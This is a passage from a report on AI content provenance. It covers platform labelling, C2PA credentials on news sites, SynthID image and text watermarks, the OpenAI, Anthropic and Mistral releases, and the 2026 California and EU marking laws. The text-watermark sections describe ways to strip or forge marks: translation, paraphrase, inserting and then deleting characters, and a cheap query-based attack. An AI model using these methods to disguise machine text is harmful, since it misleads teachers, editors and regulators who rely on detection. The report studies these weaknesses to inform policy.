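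That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators added themselves, so nobody outside TikTok can tell how many labels came from credentials. It also doesn't show what share of AI-generated content was labeled. Four months before the coalition's announcement, TikTok had failed to label about two-thirds of Indicator's test files, and a platform of its size could miss that share of AI-generated content and still apply three billion labels.

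### News sites

News organisations ought to find credentials easier to preserve than social networks do, because they choose every picture on their sites and employ people to know where the pictures came from. Since 2026, IPTC has used a program called Metawatch to check several hundred news sites every month. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, the program examines the main picture in up to 20 recent articles from each site.

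A check of news sites around the world on 1 July 2026 found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* lists the signers as the AI company OpenAI for six images, IPTC itself for four on its own website, Adobe for three and the design company Canva for two. No camera maker appears on the list, although an Adobe signature can be added after one from a camera.

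By 1 November the share had more than doubled in four months to 0.54%, or about 40 of the 7,350 images in IPTC's *Metawatch*. IPTC's own four signed pictures now failed validation, and IPTC files them under "other_invalid" without a more specific reason.

Publishers' pictures often lack other metadata besides C2PA. In the same run, 377 of 477 publishers had no IPTC metadata on any picture examined, not even a photographer's name. Some publishers strip the data themselves. Others lose it through a content delivery network, a set of rented servers that store copies of a site's pictures close to its readers and often resize them automatically. Metawatch examines only the final file, so it usually can't identify who removed the data or whether it was ever there.

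The Washington Post, whose reporters caught eight platforms stripping credentials, is among the sites where Metawatch found no embedded metadata. In 2019 the image-tracking company IMATAG had found credit information in 31% of the paper's pictures. USA Today's share rose from 0% in 2019 to 95% in 2026. IMATAG examined more kinds of picture than Metawatch does, so the 2019 and 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable, but USA Today's rise is too large to be an effect of sampling, and someone there evidently repaired the system.

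France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025. IPTC describes it as the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely. Viewers can see the signed files on a special page of its website.

Publishers may gain trust from this work. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* reports that in a study of roughly 2,000 news consumers in three countries, run by the Norwegian Project Reynir, provenance information increased trust in both the picture and its source. A social network can expect less benefit, since readers do not usually think of the network as the source.

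### Why platforms have done so little

Platforms have engineering work to do, because they must handle several versions of the specification and the data has to survive every program that touches the file. Even a platform that read credentials perfectly would miss many AI images, because some generators attach no metadata and users can easily remove it. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption would take time. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, thinks platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

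Quinn is mostly right, though "tomorrow" is an exaggeration. LinkedIn could read Google's manifests and Pinterest could read Meta's field, so a large technology company can do either. A newspaper with far fewer engineers than Meta repaired its own metadata. Meta itself reads C2PA data in advertisements, and Social Media Today reports that it labels ads made with other companies' AI tools.

Fear of wrong labels is a better excuse, because Meta has applied them. In May 2024 it began marking images "Made with AI" when their metadata showed that someone had used an AI tool, and photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Lawler's *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’* mentions one that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, had taken on film 40 years earlier. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024)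 explains that several Photoshop tools could trigger the label on a picture at least 99% untouched by AI.

The metadata in such cases could accurately record that the photographer had used an AI tool for some of the editing, but Meta turned that into a statement about the whole picture. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". It later presented the episode as a lesson in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, noting that the new label covers content that people made or merely edited with AI. The vaguer label calmed the argument, but on its own it doesn't tell a viewer whether someone removed a speck of dust or invented the entire scene.

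Creators have kept complaining about mistaken labels. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) describes people who pride themselves on not using AI and regard a mistaken label as a "scarlet letter". But some of these errors come from classifiers that guess from a picture's appearance, and signed metadata would reduce them. Fear of mislabeling also can't explain why Google and Meta failed to label images from their own generators, which they had the least reason to doubt were AI-made.

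In May 2026, YouTube began labelling videos with significant AI use even if their creators had not disclosed it. Creators can contest a label, but according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*, not if C2PA metadata confirms that AI generated the whole video. This is one of the few clear cases of a platform relying on a credential to make a decision. It is also a fairly safe use, since few people would forge metadata to show that their own video was AI-generated.

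Platforms are probably reluctant to label content more because they gain nothing from it than because of engineering cost or fear of errors. Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labels do inform people that content is fake, so viewers benefit. But the platform pays for the software, handles the complaints and may lose some of the attention that a striking fake attracts. The page behind the Haifa video was eligible to earn money through one of Meta's own programmes until Meta removed the page. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

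Platforms have become more active as legal deadlines approach. California's duties for large platforms are due to begin in 2027. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was testing automatic AI labels in November 2026. On 2 December Instagram announced that it would stop recommending creators who fail to label realistic AI content. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram had already required these labels and admits its systems will sometimes be wrong. Creators who think it has made a mistake can ask for a review. The change gives honest creators a stronger reason to label their work, but Instagram still has to detect AI content itself to catch the operator of a fake news page.

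## SynthID: one company's watermark becomes a shared one

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, puts a sign of a picture's origin in the picture itself, where it can remain after a platform or a screenshot has discarded the metadata. In August 2023 it covered only Google's images. Google later extended it to video and audio, and to text using a quite different method. By the autumn of 2026, several of Google's competitors had adopted it.

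### How a pattern survives in the pixels

In a simplified watermark, a program has a secret list that assigns a plus or minus to every pixel of a 512-by-512-pixel picture. The program makes each plus pixel one step brighter and each minus pixel one step darker on a scale of 255 steps, a change nobody can see.

A detector with the same list subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, flips the sign wherever the list has a minus, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture, the list is unrelated to the image, so the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel. In a marked picture, each of the 262,144 pixels also adds one to the total.

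The cancelling is never exact. If pixels typically differ from the average by 50 steps, chance produces totals of around 50 × √262,144, or 25,600, in either direction. The watermark adds 262,144, about ten times as much, so the detector will almost always find it. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, the ratio falls to about five, which is still enough for detection as long as the detector can work out which part of the pattern remains.

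A screenshot copies the displayed image into a new file, which keeps the watermark's tiny differences in brightness but not the original file's metadata. Resizing and compression disturb individual pixels, but many of those errors cancel out.

According to PPC Land, SynthID replaces the fixed list with an encoder that adds the signal and a matching decoder that looks for it. In a sound file, the signal sits in the waveform. A signal is likely to survive a screenshot, but OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, lists screenshots, compression and cropping among the things that can weaken or erase it.

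A watermark also holds much less information than a C2PA manifest. OpenAI explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it uses both because the metadata supplies the detail and the watermark is a backup if the metadata is lost.

### Fifty image generators in 2025

Few image generators used any invisible watermark when SynthID began to spread beyond Google. For *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2026) tested 50 widely used generators at Maastricht University in the first half of 2025. Ten came from companies that offer their own models to the public, such as OpenAI and Google. Another 30 came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and the last ten were popular models and apps on Hugging Face.

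The researchers made at least two images with each generator on its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student" and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused to depict Trump, they asked instead for an image of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They also read each product's documentation and any public code, inspected the images' metadata, and ran the watermark detectors developers had made available.

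| Kind of provider | Generators tested | With machine-readable marking | With a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies offering their own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Apps that name the outside model they use | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps that don't name their model | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| **All** | **50** | **19 (38%)** | **9 (18%)** |

The 38% figure is generous, because five of the 19 generators marked only some of their images and six relied on ordinary metadata alone. Another five used Content Credentials, four of them together with a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the picture that can match it to a stored record. Only eight used an invisible watermark. Google's Gemini was the only one of the 50 with SynthID, and the other seven used a free watermarking library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open image models,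 use in some of their own models.

Visible labels were rarer still. In the latest version of the study, nine generators (18%) used them. In five of the nine, users could avoid the label by changing a setting or, in some cases, by paying. The abstract of an earlier version gave 8%, but the results in that version also showed nine generators.

The companies that marked their images were mostly large and well funded. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that marking served these companies' own interests, since many also run a search engine or social platform that unmarked AI images could clutter, and AI models get worse when trained on too much AI-generated material. A small app that pays to use another company's model has less to gain from marking its images.

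Apps built on a model often lacked its developer's marks. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both used watermarks, but the researchers found none in images from the five widely downloaded models they ran on Hugging Face's test page. Developers who used a model through its owner's paid API didn't automatically get the owner's marking either.

The study counts products rather than images, so ChatGPT has the same weight as an obscure phone app. The share of AI images that carried a mark could have been well above 38%. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies kept secret, and some images may have lost metadata during download.

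### From Google's products to its rivals'

Google's own output accounts for much of SynthID's early growth. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) reported over 10 billion watermarked pieces of content in May 2025. A year later, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) reported over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026, the number of watermarked images and videos had passed 180 billion, according to Google figures in gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

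Taken at face value, these totals imply roughly 250 million new items a day in the year to May 2026 and more than 550 million a day afterwards. The comparison is rough because the 2025 total may have included text and sound. All the figures also include pictures that people generated and then deleted.

The chipmaker Nvidia became the first outside partner in early 2025, starting with videos from a preview of Cosmos, its family of models that simulate the physical world. In May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers. That month Google also named Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as adopters. OpenAI added the mark to supported audio in July.

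Apple was next, announcing in June that images from its Image Playground generator and photographs that users adjust with its AI tools would automatically include a hidden SynthID watermark (Apple, 2026). Both changes were due in the autumn with iOS 27. When a developer asked Apple's engineers that month how someone could tell that iOS 27 had edited a photo with AI, they mentioned only metadata, which records which AI tool was used (Apple, *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab*, 2026).

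Marking edited photographs with SynthID will make a positive result harder to interpret. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. But Apple's editing tools can extend the edges of a genuine photograph so that its owner can straighten the horizon, and that picture will also carry the mark. If a screenshot removes the metadata naming the tool, a viewer could mistake a real family photo for one generated by AI. Meta's "Made with AI" label caused the same confusion. Google's detector can highlight the areas most likely to contain the mark, which would help if Apple marks only the parts that its AI has filled in.

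### Who checks for the mark

In May 2025 Google opened its detector to a small group of testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. It later added a check to the Gemini app, where users can upload a file and ask whether AI made it. By May 2026 people had used this check 50 million times, about once for every 2,000 images and videos Google had marked. Most pictures don't need checking, so the low ratio isn't a failure in itself, but far more effort has clearly gone into marking files than into reading the marks.

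Google then made checking easier. It added the check to Search in May 2026 and announced that Chrome would follow within weeks. On 7 October it opened a separate website where anyone can test a picture, video or sound file. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) says the site covers Google's AI and tools from industry partners. Simons lists those partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

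SynthID is on by default at Google and for OpenAI's images, but there is much less evidence that anyone relies on it. Google has been testing a paid detection service with companies including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, and suggests uses such as sorting feeds and catching insurance fraud. But InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* describes a service that also looks for telltale noise and flaws in the pixels. This makes it at least partly a classifier, so a company that rejects a picture based on its results may not have relied on a watermark.

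### Why competitors adopted it

OpenAI had already tried visible marks on its Sora videos, a watermark in its Voice Engine speech tool, and a classifier that guessed whether its own model had made an image. By 2026 Google had run SynthID across its own products for nearly three years, so another company could add it without inventing a new method and discovering its weaknesses through failures.

Adopters also risk little customer goodwill, because customers can't see the watermark. In the Maastricht sample, eight of the ten companies with their own models used hidden marking, but only two put a visible label on the picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the shortage of visible labels to their effect on users rather than to cost or technical difficulty. Some smaller companies used the label to sell subscriptions that removed it.

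Google's biggest advantage over other companies with good watermarks is probably that it controls popular products where people can check for one. A company that launches its own watermark has to persuade people to install or visit a new detector, and the mark is of little use until they do. If it adopts SynthID instead, it can hope to have its mark read in Search, Chrome and Gemini, which people already use. Unlike Content Credentials, the mark can also reach the reader even if the social network in between does nothing to preserve it.

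The European Union's requirement to mark AI-generated content, which took effect in August 2026, probably explains much of the timing. OpenAI, Kakao, ElevenLabs and Apple all appeared on the list of adopters in the three months before that date. Google named its SynthID partners in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), and OpenAI said it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with EU law. But Nvidia joined more than a year before the deadline, so at least one company saw enough value in the watermark to adopt it without an imminent deadline.

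Apple had another reason to choose SynthID over a different watermark. It built its newest AI models with Google, using Gemini models, so its main supplier also owned the watermark.

### One company's detector

Two companies can use the same watermarking method and still be unable to read each other's marks. The secret list in the simplified example acts as a key, and each company can have its own. A detector with a different list would find nothing. OpenAI's public checker looks for SynthID marks in OpenAI's images and audio but doesn't detect content from other companies' models. The European Broadcasting Union, or EBU, warned journalists that Google's detector was likewise limited to Google's content. A reporter with a suspicious picture had to try one company's site after another, and negative results still didn't prove that the picture wasn't AI-generated.

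Google's October website removes some of that work but makes people more dependent on Google. Anyone can now use it to check whether a file carries the mark, but outsiders can't run the same test on their own computers, measure how often it is wrong, or keep it going if Google withdraws it. A newsroom must also upload the picture to Google, which is a poor choice if a source leaked it in confidence.

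A good argument for keeping the detector closed is that someone with unlimited queries can learn what it responds to and may be able to use that knowledge to evade it. OpenAI limits how often developers may use its checker and forbids them from using repeated queries to reverse-engineer the watermark.

The Maastricht study provides some of the best evidence for making detectors public. Six of the apps it tested did not disclose that they used an invisible watermark. The researchers found the marks only because the free library that produced them came with a detector anyone could run. Meta says it adds an invisible watermark to AI images but had not shared a detector, so outsiders could not check the claim.

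*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) extends this complaint to the whole industry. Developers have no agreed test of how well a watermark withstands editing, so a company can install a weak watermark and claim to have complied, and a regulator can't easily disprove it. The paper proposes technical standards, independent audits and enforceable requirements.

Audits seem the best way to resolve this dispute. Google could give an accredited laboratory full access to the detector and let it publish error rates, without giving forgers the same access. A public website helps people check a picture, but it can't replace an audit.

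Outsiders also have trouble checking what a hidden mark contains. The essay *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026), on the technology site brand, cites Google's research on a version of SynthID that can store 136 bits in a picture 512 pixels square. A 64-bit number could give every user of any service a separate identifier and would leave 72 bits to protect it against damage. The essay argues that a company could link such a number to a person's name and address.

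The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that the marks have room for account numbers. The essay gives no evidence that Google or OpenAI puts them there. OpenAI tells developers not to infer an account or an individual creator from a result. Still, a user who worries about this can rely only on the companies' assurances. An auditor with access to the decoder could determine whether the marks contain account numbers.

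### Generators that leave no mark

SynthID covers only its partners' products. In May 2026, the Ars Technica article *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* pointed out that many public image generators still add no watermark, and that anyone can train an open model for their own purposes. People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves can remove the watermarking step, and the developer has no practical way to prevent this.

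Rijsbosch and colleagues propose that developers build the watermark into the way the model generates a picture, rather than adding it afterwards. Apps would then mark their pictures by default, and an app maker would have to work to remove the mark. Because a few developers supply the models behind many apps, a change at Stability AI or Black Forest Labs could reach dozens of products at once. Hugging Face could also require marking for the models it hosts.

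That would help with the many app makers who leave out a watermark because nobody prompted them to consider one. It would do much less to stop a determined forger, who can choose an older model or train a new one. The researchers expect this problem to get harder as models shrink and more people can run them at home. For now, SynthID is most likely to detect fakes that people made with a popular product and posted without much thought.

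## Text watermarking: shelved in 2024, deployed in 2026

Text has no pixels to alter, so its watermark has to be in the choice of words. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised a method for this at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. OpenAI built the tool but withheld it. Between August and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral all released text watermarks, citing the same European law.

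### How word choices carry a mark

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" and most readers won't care which. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%.

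Aaronson replaced the random draw with numbers that only look random. A secret key, combined with the last few words, produces a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The model picks the candidate with the highest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the candidate's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.8. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "grey" scores 0.8^(1/0.4), or about 0.57, so the model writes "grey".

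Across many contexts, this rule picks each word exactly as often as its probability requires. But the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*, and anyone with the key can recompute those values and see that they are too high to be luck. The detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the model's probabilities.

One drawback is that the key determines every word choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same reply each time. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, makes the choice more random by running a tournament between candidate words.

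In a simplified tournament with one round, the model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. The higher number wins, and a coin toss settles ties. A reader's chance of seeing each word stays the same. If "overcast" has a 60% chance, both draws are "overcast" 36% of the time. The draws differ 48% of the time, and "overcast" wins half of those contests, which adds 24% and brings its total to 60%. SynthID-Text plays more rounds, with new 0s and 1s in each, so that every word carries more evidence of the watermark.

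To check a text, the detector counts the ones. In 200 words of unmarked text, it will find about 100, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) of about 7. In marked text, a contest between two different words produces a 1 unless both were given a 0, so the chance of a 1 is three in four. If the two candidates differ for half of the 200 words, the expected count is 100 × ¾ + 100 × ½ = 125, which is 3.5 standard deviations above chance. A detector that flagged texts with at least 117 ones would catch about 90% of such marked texts and wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked ones.

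### Text that barely takes a mark

If the model has so little freedom that only 5% of the draws differ, the expected count is 10 × ¾ + 190 × ½, or 102.5, which no detector can tell from chance. The watermark's effect grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows only with its square root, so reaching 3.5 standard deviations again would take about 20,000 words. Short passages are hard to detect even when the model can choose freely. In 50 words with half the draws differing, the expected count is about 31 ones instead of 25, a difference of less than two standard deviations.

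When a model is generating a factual statement, there are often few likely next words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both draws will almost certainly be "Mathematica", in which case the key cannot affect which word is chosen.

Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because changing one term can break a program, although comments can still carry it. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, told a reader that most code leaves plenty of freedom, since a programmer can name variables in many ways and write either c=a+b or c=b+a. He is probably right about long programs. But developers often run their code through a formatting tool, and the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that this can scramble any watermark in it.

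Replacing one word changes its keyed number and those of the next few words, because each number also depends on the words just before it. If the key uses the four preceding words, a number stays the same only if all five words do. Someone who changes a quarter of the words at random therefore leaves about 24% of the numbers intact (0.75⁵), and the expected count in the 200-word example falls from 125 to about 106, well within the range of chance. Changes confined to one paragraph do much less harm, because the other paragraphs keep their full signal.

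### The tool OpenAI kept back

Aaronson first described the scheme publicly in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He said that Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had built a working prototype and that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal. He hoped OpenAI would include it in future GPT releases. He thought it could make it harder to plagiarize, mass-produce propaganda, or imitate someone's writing style to incriminate them. He had considered storing every reply in a database instead, but checking a text against the database could reveal how other people were using GPT.

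A student in the audience asked him to delay the tool until May 2026 so that the student could graduate first. OpenAI released its first text watermark in October 2026.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), it was said to be 99.9% effective given enough text. It was unclear how well it worked on heavily edited text, so the figure is a poor guide to whether it would detect an essay that a student had reworked.

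OpenAI had also surveyed the public twice in April 2023, according to the *Journal*'s account, which Willison (2024) quotes in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. In one survey, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations, and almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

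After the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI confirmed that it had developed a watermark and explained its hesitation in a statement reproduced in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. The company said the watermark held up well against local changes, but that determined users could easily remove it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. The last method works because the key uses the preceding words. ChatGPT chose each word with the characters in place, so the detector computes different numbers once they are gone.

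OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers. A classifier that guesses from style can mistake a person's own prose for a machine's. A watermark would correctly show that ChatGPT had chosen the words, but a teacher or employer might still draw the wrong conclusion. A commenter on Language Log described a colleague, a professor and non-native English speaker, who has ChatGPT draft routine emails and then edits them. Few people would call that cheating, yet the emails could carry the same watermark as an essay written entirely by ChatGPT.

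Aaronson remembers the decision differently, and writes that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor that didn't do it. Willison thought the competitive problem was real, because determined cheats could switch to another model, which would make a watermark ineffective and bad for business.

The commercial worry was probably decisive. When OpenAI released a text watermark two years later, people could still defeat it by rewording or translating the text, so this weakness alone cannot have prevented a release. But the company's doubts were real, and its narrow 2026 release, with tight limits on who may use the detector, suggests it still has them.

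The 30% in the survey were answering a question about a rival that did not watermark, so a rule covering every large company would have removed much of the risk. Aaronson had hoped that California would provide such a rule, but its law did not cover text.

### Google's test on live traffic

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, without waiting for a law to require it, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Before publishing the method, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some of Gemini's users and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates with those of the unmarked model. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

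This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm ordinary replies. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are crude, and a novelist might care about differences that most users never rate, but an effect large enough to annoy many people should have shown up.

The test is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's fear of losing users, because people who don't know that their text is marked have no reason to leave over it. Google also heavily restricted access to its text detector, so a student who used Gemini had little chance of getting caught. Google therefore probably risked little by adopting the watermark early, but the mark was also of little use to anyone else. Aaronson says his academic colleagues kept begging him for a way to check their students' work, and he mostly sends them to Pangram, a classifier that doesn't use watermarks.

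### Three releases in four months

Anthropic went furthest, using a version of SynthID-Text to watermark text worldwide from every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the text has no visible label, that the watermark cannot be turned off, and that Anthropic first disclosed the change in a help page rather than a product announcement. Because the watermark is part of how the model picks words, it also appears in text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

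By November, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed several older models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how much its word choices vary.

Anthropic says it adopted watermarking to comply with the EU's AI Act. The law didn't require Anthropic to watermark a reply to someone in Singapore, but the company says it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region. UNU suspects that a single worldwide system was also simpler and cheaper.

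On 5 October, OpenAI announced an invisible text watermark for ChatGPT and Codex, limited to eligible users in the EU and arriving over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

Mistral followed on 2 December, the last day of the law's transition period for existing systems. Its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says marking is always on in the Vibe app, including for other companies' models that Vibe hosts. Marking is off by default for developers who use Mistral's API or its Studio service, because some may prefer to add a different marking system to their own products.

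If Mistral's customers don't set the option and add no marking of their own, their apps will produce unmarked text, as many apps in the Maastricht study produced unmarked images.

| Company | Where text marking is on by default | Where it is optional | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | – | A restricted group |
| Anthropic | All supported Claude models, worldwide | – | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
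| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users, in a rollout announced in October | API, for some models | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Mistral | Vibe | API and Studio | Anyone |

Information Age reported in August that Microsoft and Meta had also agreed to the EU's code on marking AI content. For text, that puts them only at the announced level. Microsoft's cloud carries watermarked text from Claude, but the watermark is Anthropic's.

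### What OpenAI's tests found

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the test results OpenAI published with its watermarking method, textGrain. With the detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rate for mathematics was substantially lower. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

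These results closely fit the simplified tournament. Detection is easier in longer texts, harder when the subject allows fewer acceptable wordings, and much harder after scattered edits. The results also make OpenAI's older 99.9% figure look like a best case, though the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI has not said which conditions produced its figure and textGrain is a newer method.

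textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the key may replace, so that replies stay varied. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that its design has a cost. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which editing has left a fraction *n*^(−*p*) of the positions marked. The model's favourite token at each step has a probability of 1 − *n*^(−*q*), so a larger *q* means less freedom. For very long texts, a detector can find a watermark like Aaronson's whenever 2*p* + *q* is less than 1. In the basic version of textGrain, 2*p* + 2*q* has to be less than 1, which is a stricter condition.

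In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, *q* is ¼. The formulas then give a limit of about 3% of positions surviving for Aaronson's watermark and about 10% for textGrain. The theorem ignores constant factors, so these percentages show the size of the gap rather than the performance of a real detector.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to textGrain's design. They built a toy watermark that preserves just as much randomness but remains detectable in a case where textGrain isn't. They also found that the detector in OpenAI's technical report, which adds up a score for each token, uses the evidence less efficiently than it could. Their alternative uses the same scores, so OpenAI could adopt it without changing ChatGPT's output.

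### Who gets a detector

In August Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", and Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to use it. By November the service was available only as a private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, and so can businesses that need to check their own Claude output for compliance. Mistral opened a public checking page on the day it launched its watermark.

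Scott Aaronson said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that OpenAI had resisted a public detector from the beginning because attackers could use it too. In October 2026, OpenAI also cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives as a reason to restrict access.

False positives are a serious concern in schools. Suppose that ChatGPT wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and that the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 104 essays, 9 of them written by students. If the students who used ChatGPT change enough words to cut detection to 17%, the detector would flag only 26 essays, and the same 9 would be false positives, about a third of the total. A school could require stronger evidence before the detector flags an essay, but it would then miss even more of the edited ones.

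Restricting the detector doesn't stop every attack. UNU describes research from ETH Zurich, presented in 2024, in which an attacker queried a watermarked model and learned enough from its replies to imitate the watermark. For less than $50, the researchers could strip the mark from AI text or forge it on human writing more than 80% of the time. They tested earlier watermarks, so the result doesn't prove that anyone can forge Claude's. But the attack needed only access to the model, which any paying customer has. A forged mark could make an honest writer look like a cheat, which is a strong reason not to punish anyone based on a watermark alone.

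Like the early image detectors, each new text detector recognizes only one company's output. A May 2026 study for the European Commission called existing text-marking techniques promising, but one of its five requirements was that a single detection method be feasible across companies and technologies. In December 2026, a teacher could freely check an essay only for text generated by Mistral's models.

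### Objections from users

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected to letting a watermark influence prose at all. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), he called it unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues. In a follow-up, he accepted that a watermark might not harm quality but thought this highly unlikely.

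Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood how the models work. Claude was already choosing at random among many acceptable versions, so there is no perfect original for the watermark to spoil. A reader of Aaronson's blog offered a kinder explanation, which was that Gruber had linked to a page mainly about watermarks that do change the probabilities, by favouring a secret list of words at each step. His complaint would have some force against those. Methods like Claude's leave the probabilities alone, so he would need to show that marked text is worse, and Google's test suggests that this would be hard.

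Another objection concerns people who use Claude on their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications staff who use it to clean up or translate a press release could add an AI watermark to a human draft. Anthropic answers that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so light proofreading may leave too little to detect. A translation does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it. The company acknowledges that a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. UNU doubts that a professor or hiring manager will read that warning before acting on a result.

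None of these complaints shows that customers left. ChatGPT users in the 2023 survey said what they would do if ChatGPT watermarked its text and a rival didn't. Claude is now in that position outside the EU, where it marks everything its newer models write and ChatGPT marks nothing by default. If the 30% meant what they said, Anthropic stands to lose customers.

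## The California and EU marking laws of August 2026

On 2 August 2026, California and the European Union began requiring companies to mark what their AI generators produce. Until then, using Content Credentials or a watermark was voluntary in both places.

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. The act was due to start in January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, postponed it to August, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). AB 853 also added duties for online platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and phones. The EU's rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

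| | California AI Transparency Act | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | At first, makers of generators with over 1 million monthly users; since 30 September, makers of any generator open to the public in the state | Providers of generators on the EU market |
| Content | Images, video and sound | Images, video, sound and text |
| Hidden mark | Names the company, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier | Shows that AI made or altered the content |
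| Checking tool | Free and public | Content must be detectable, by a method the law leaves open |
| Visible label | An option for users until 30 September, then dropped | A duty for organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written text |
| Systems already on the market | Covered from the first day | Had until 2 December 2026 |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
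| Who enforces it | The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels | National market surveillance authorities |

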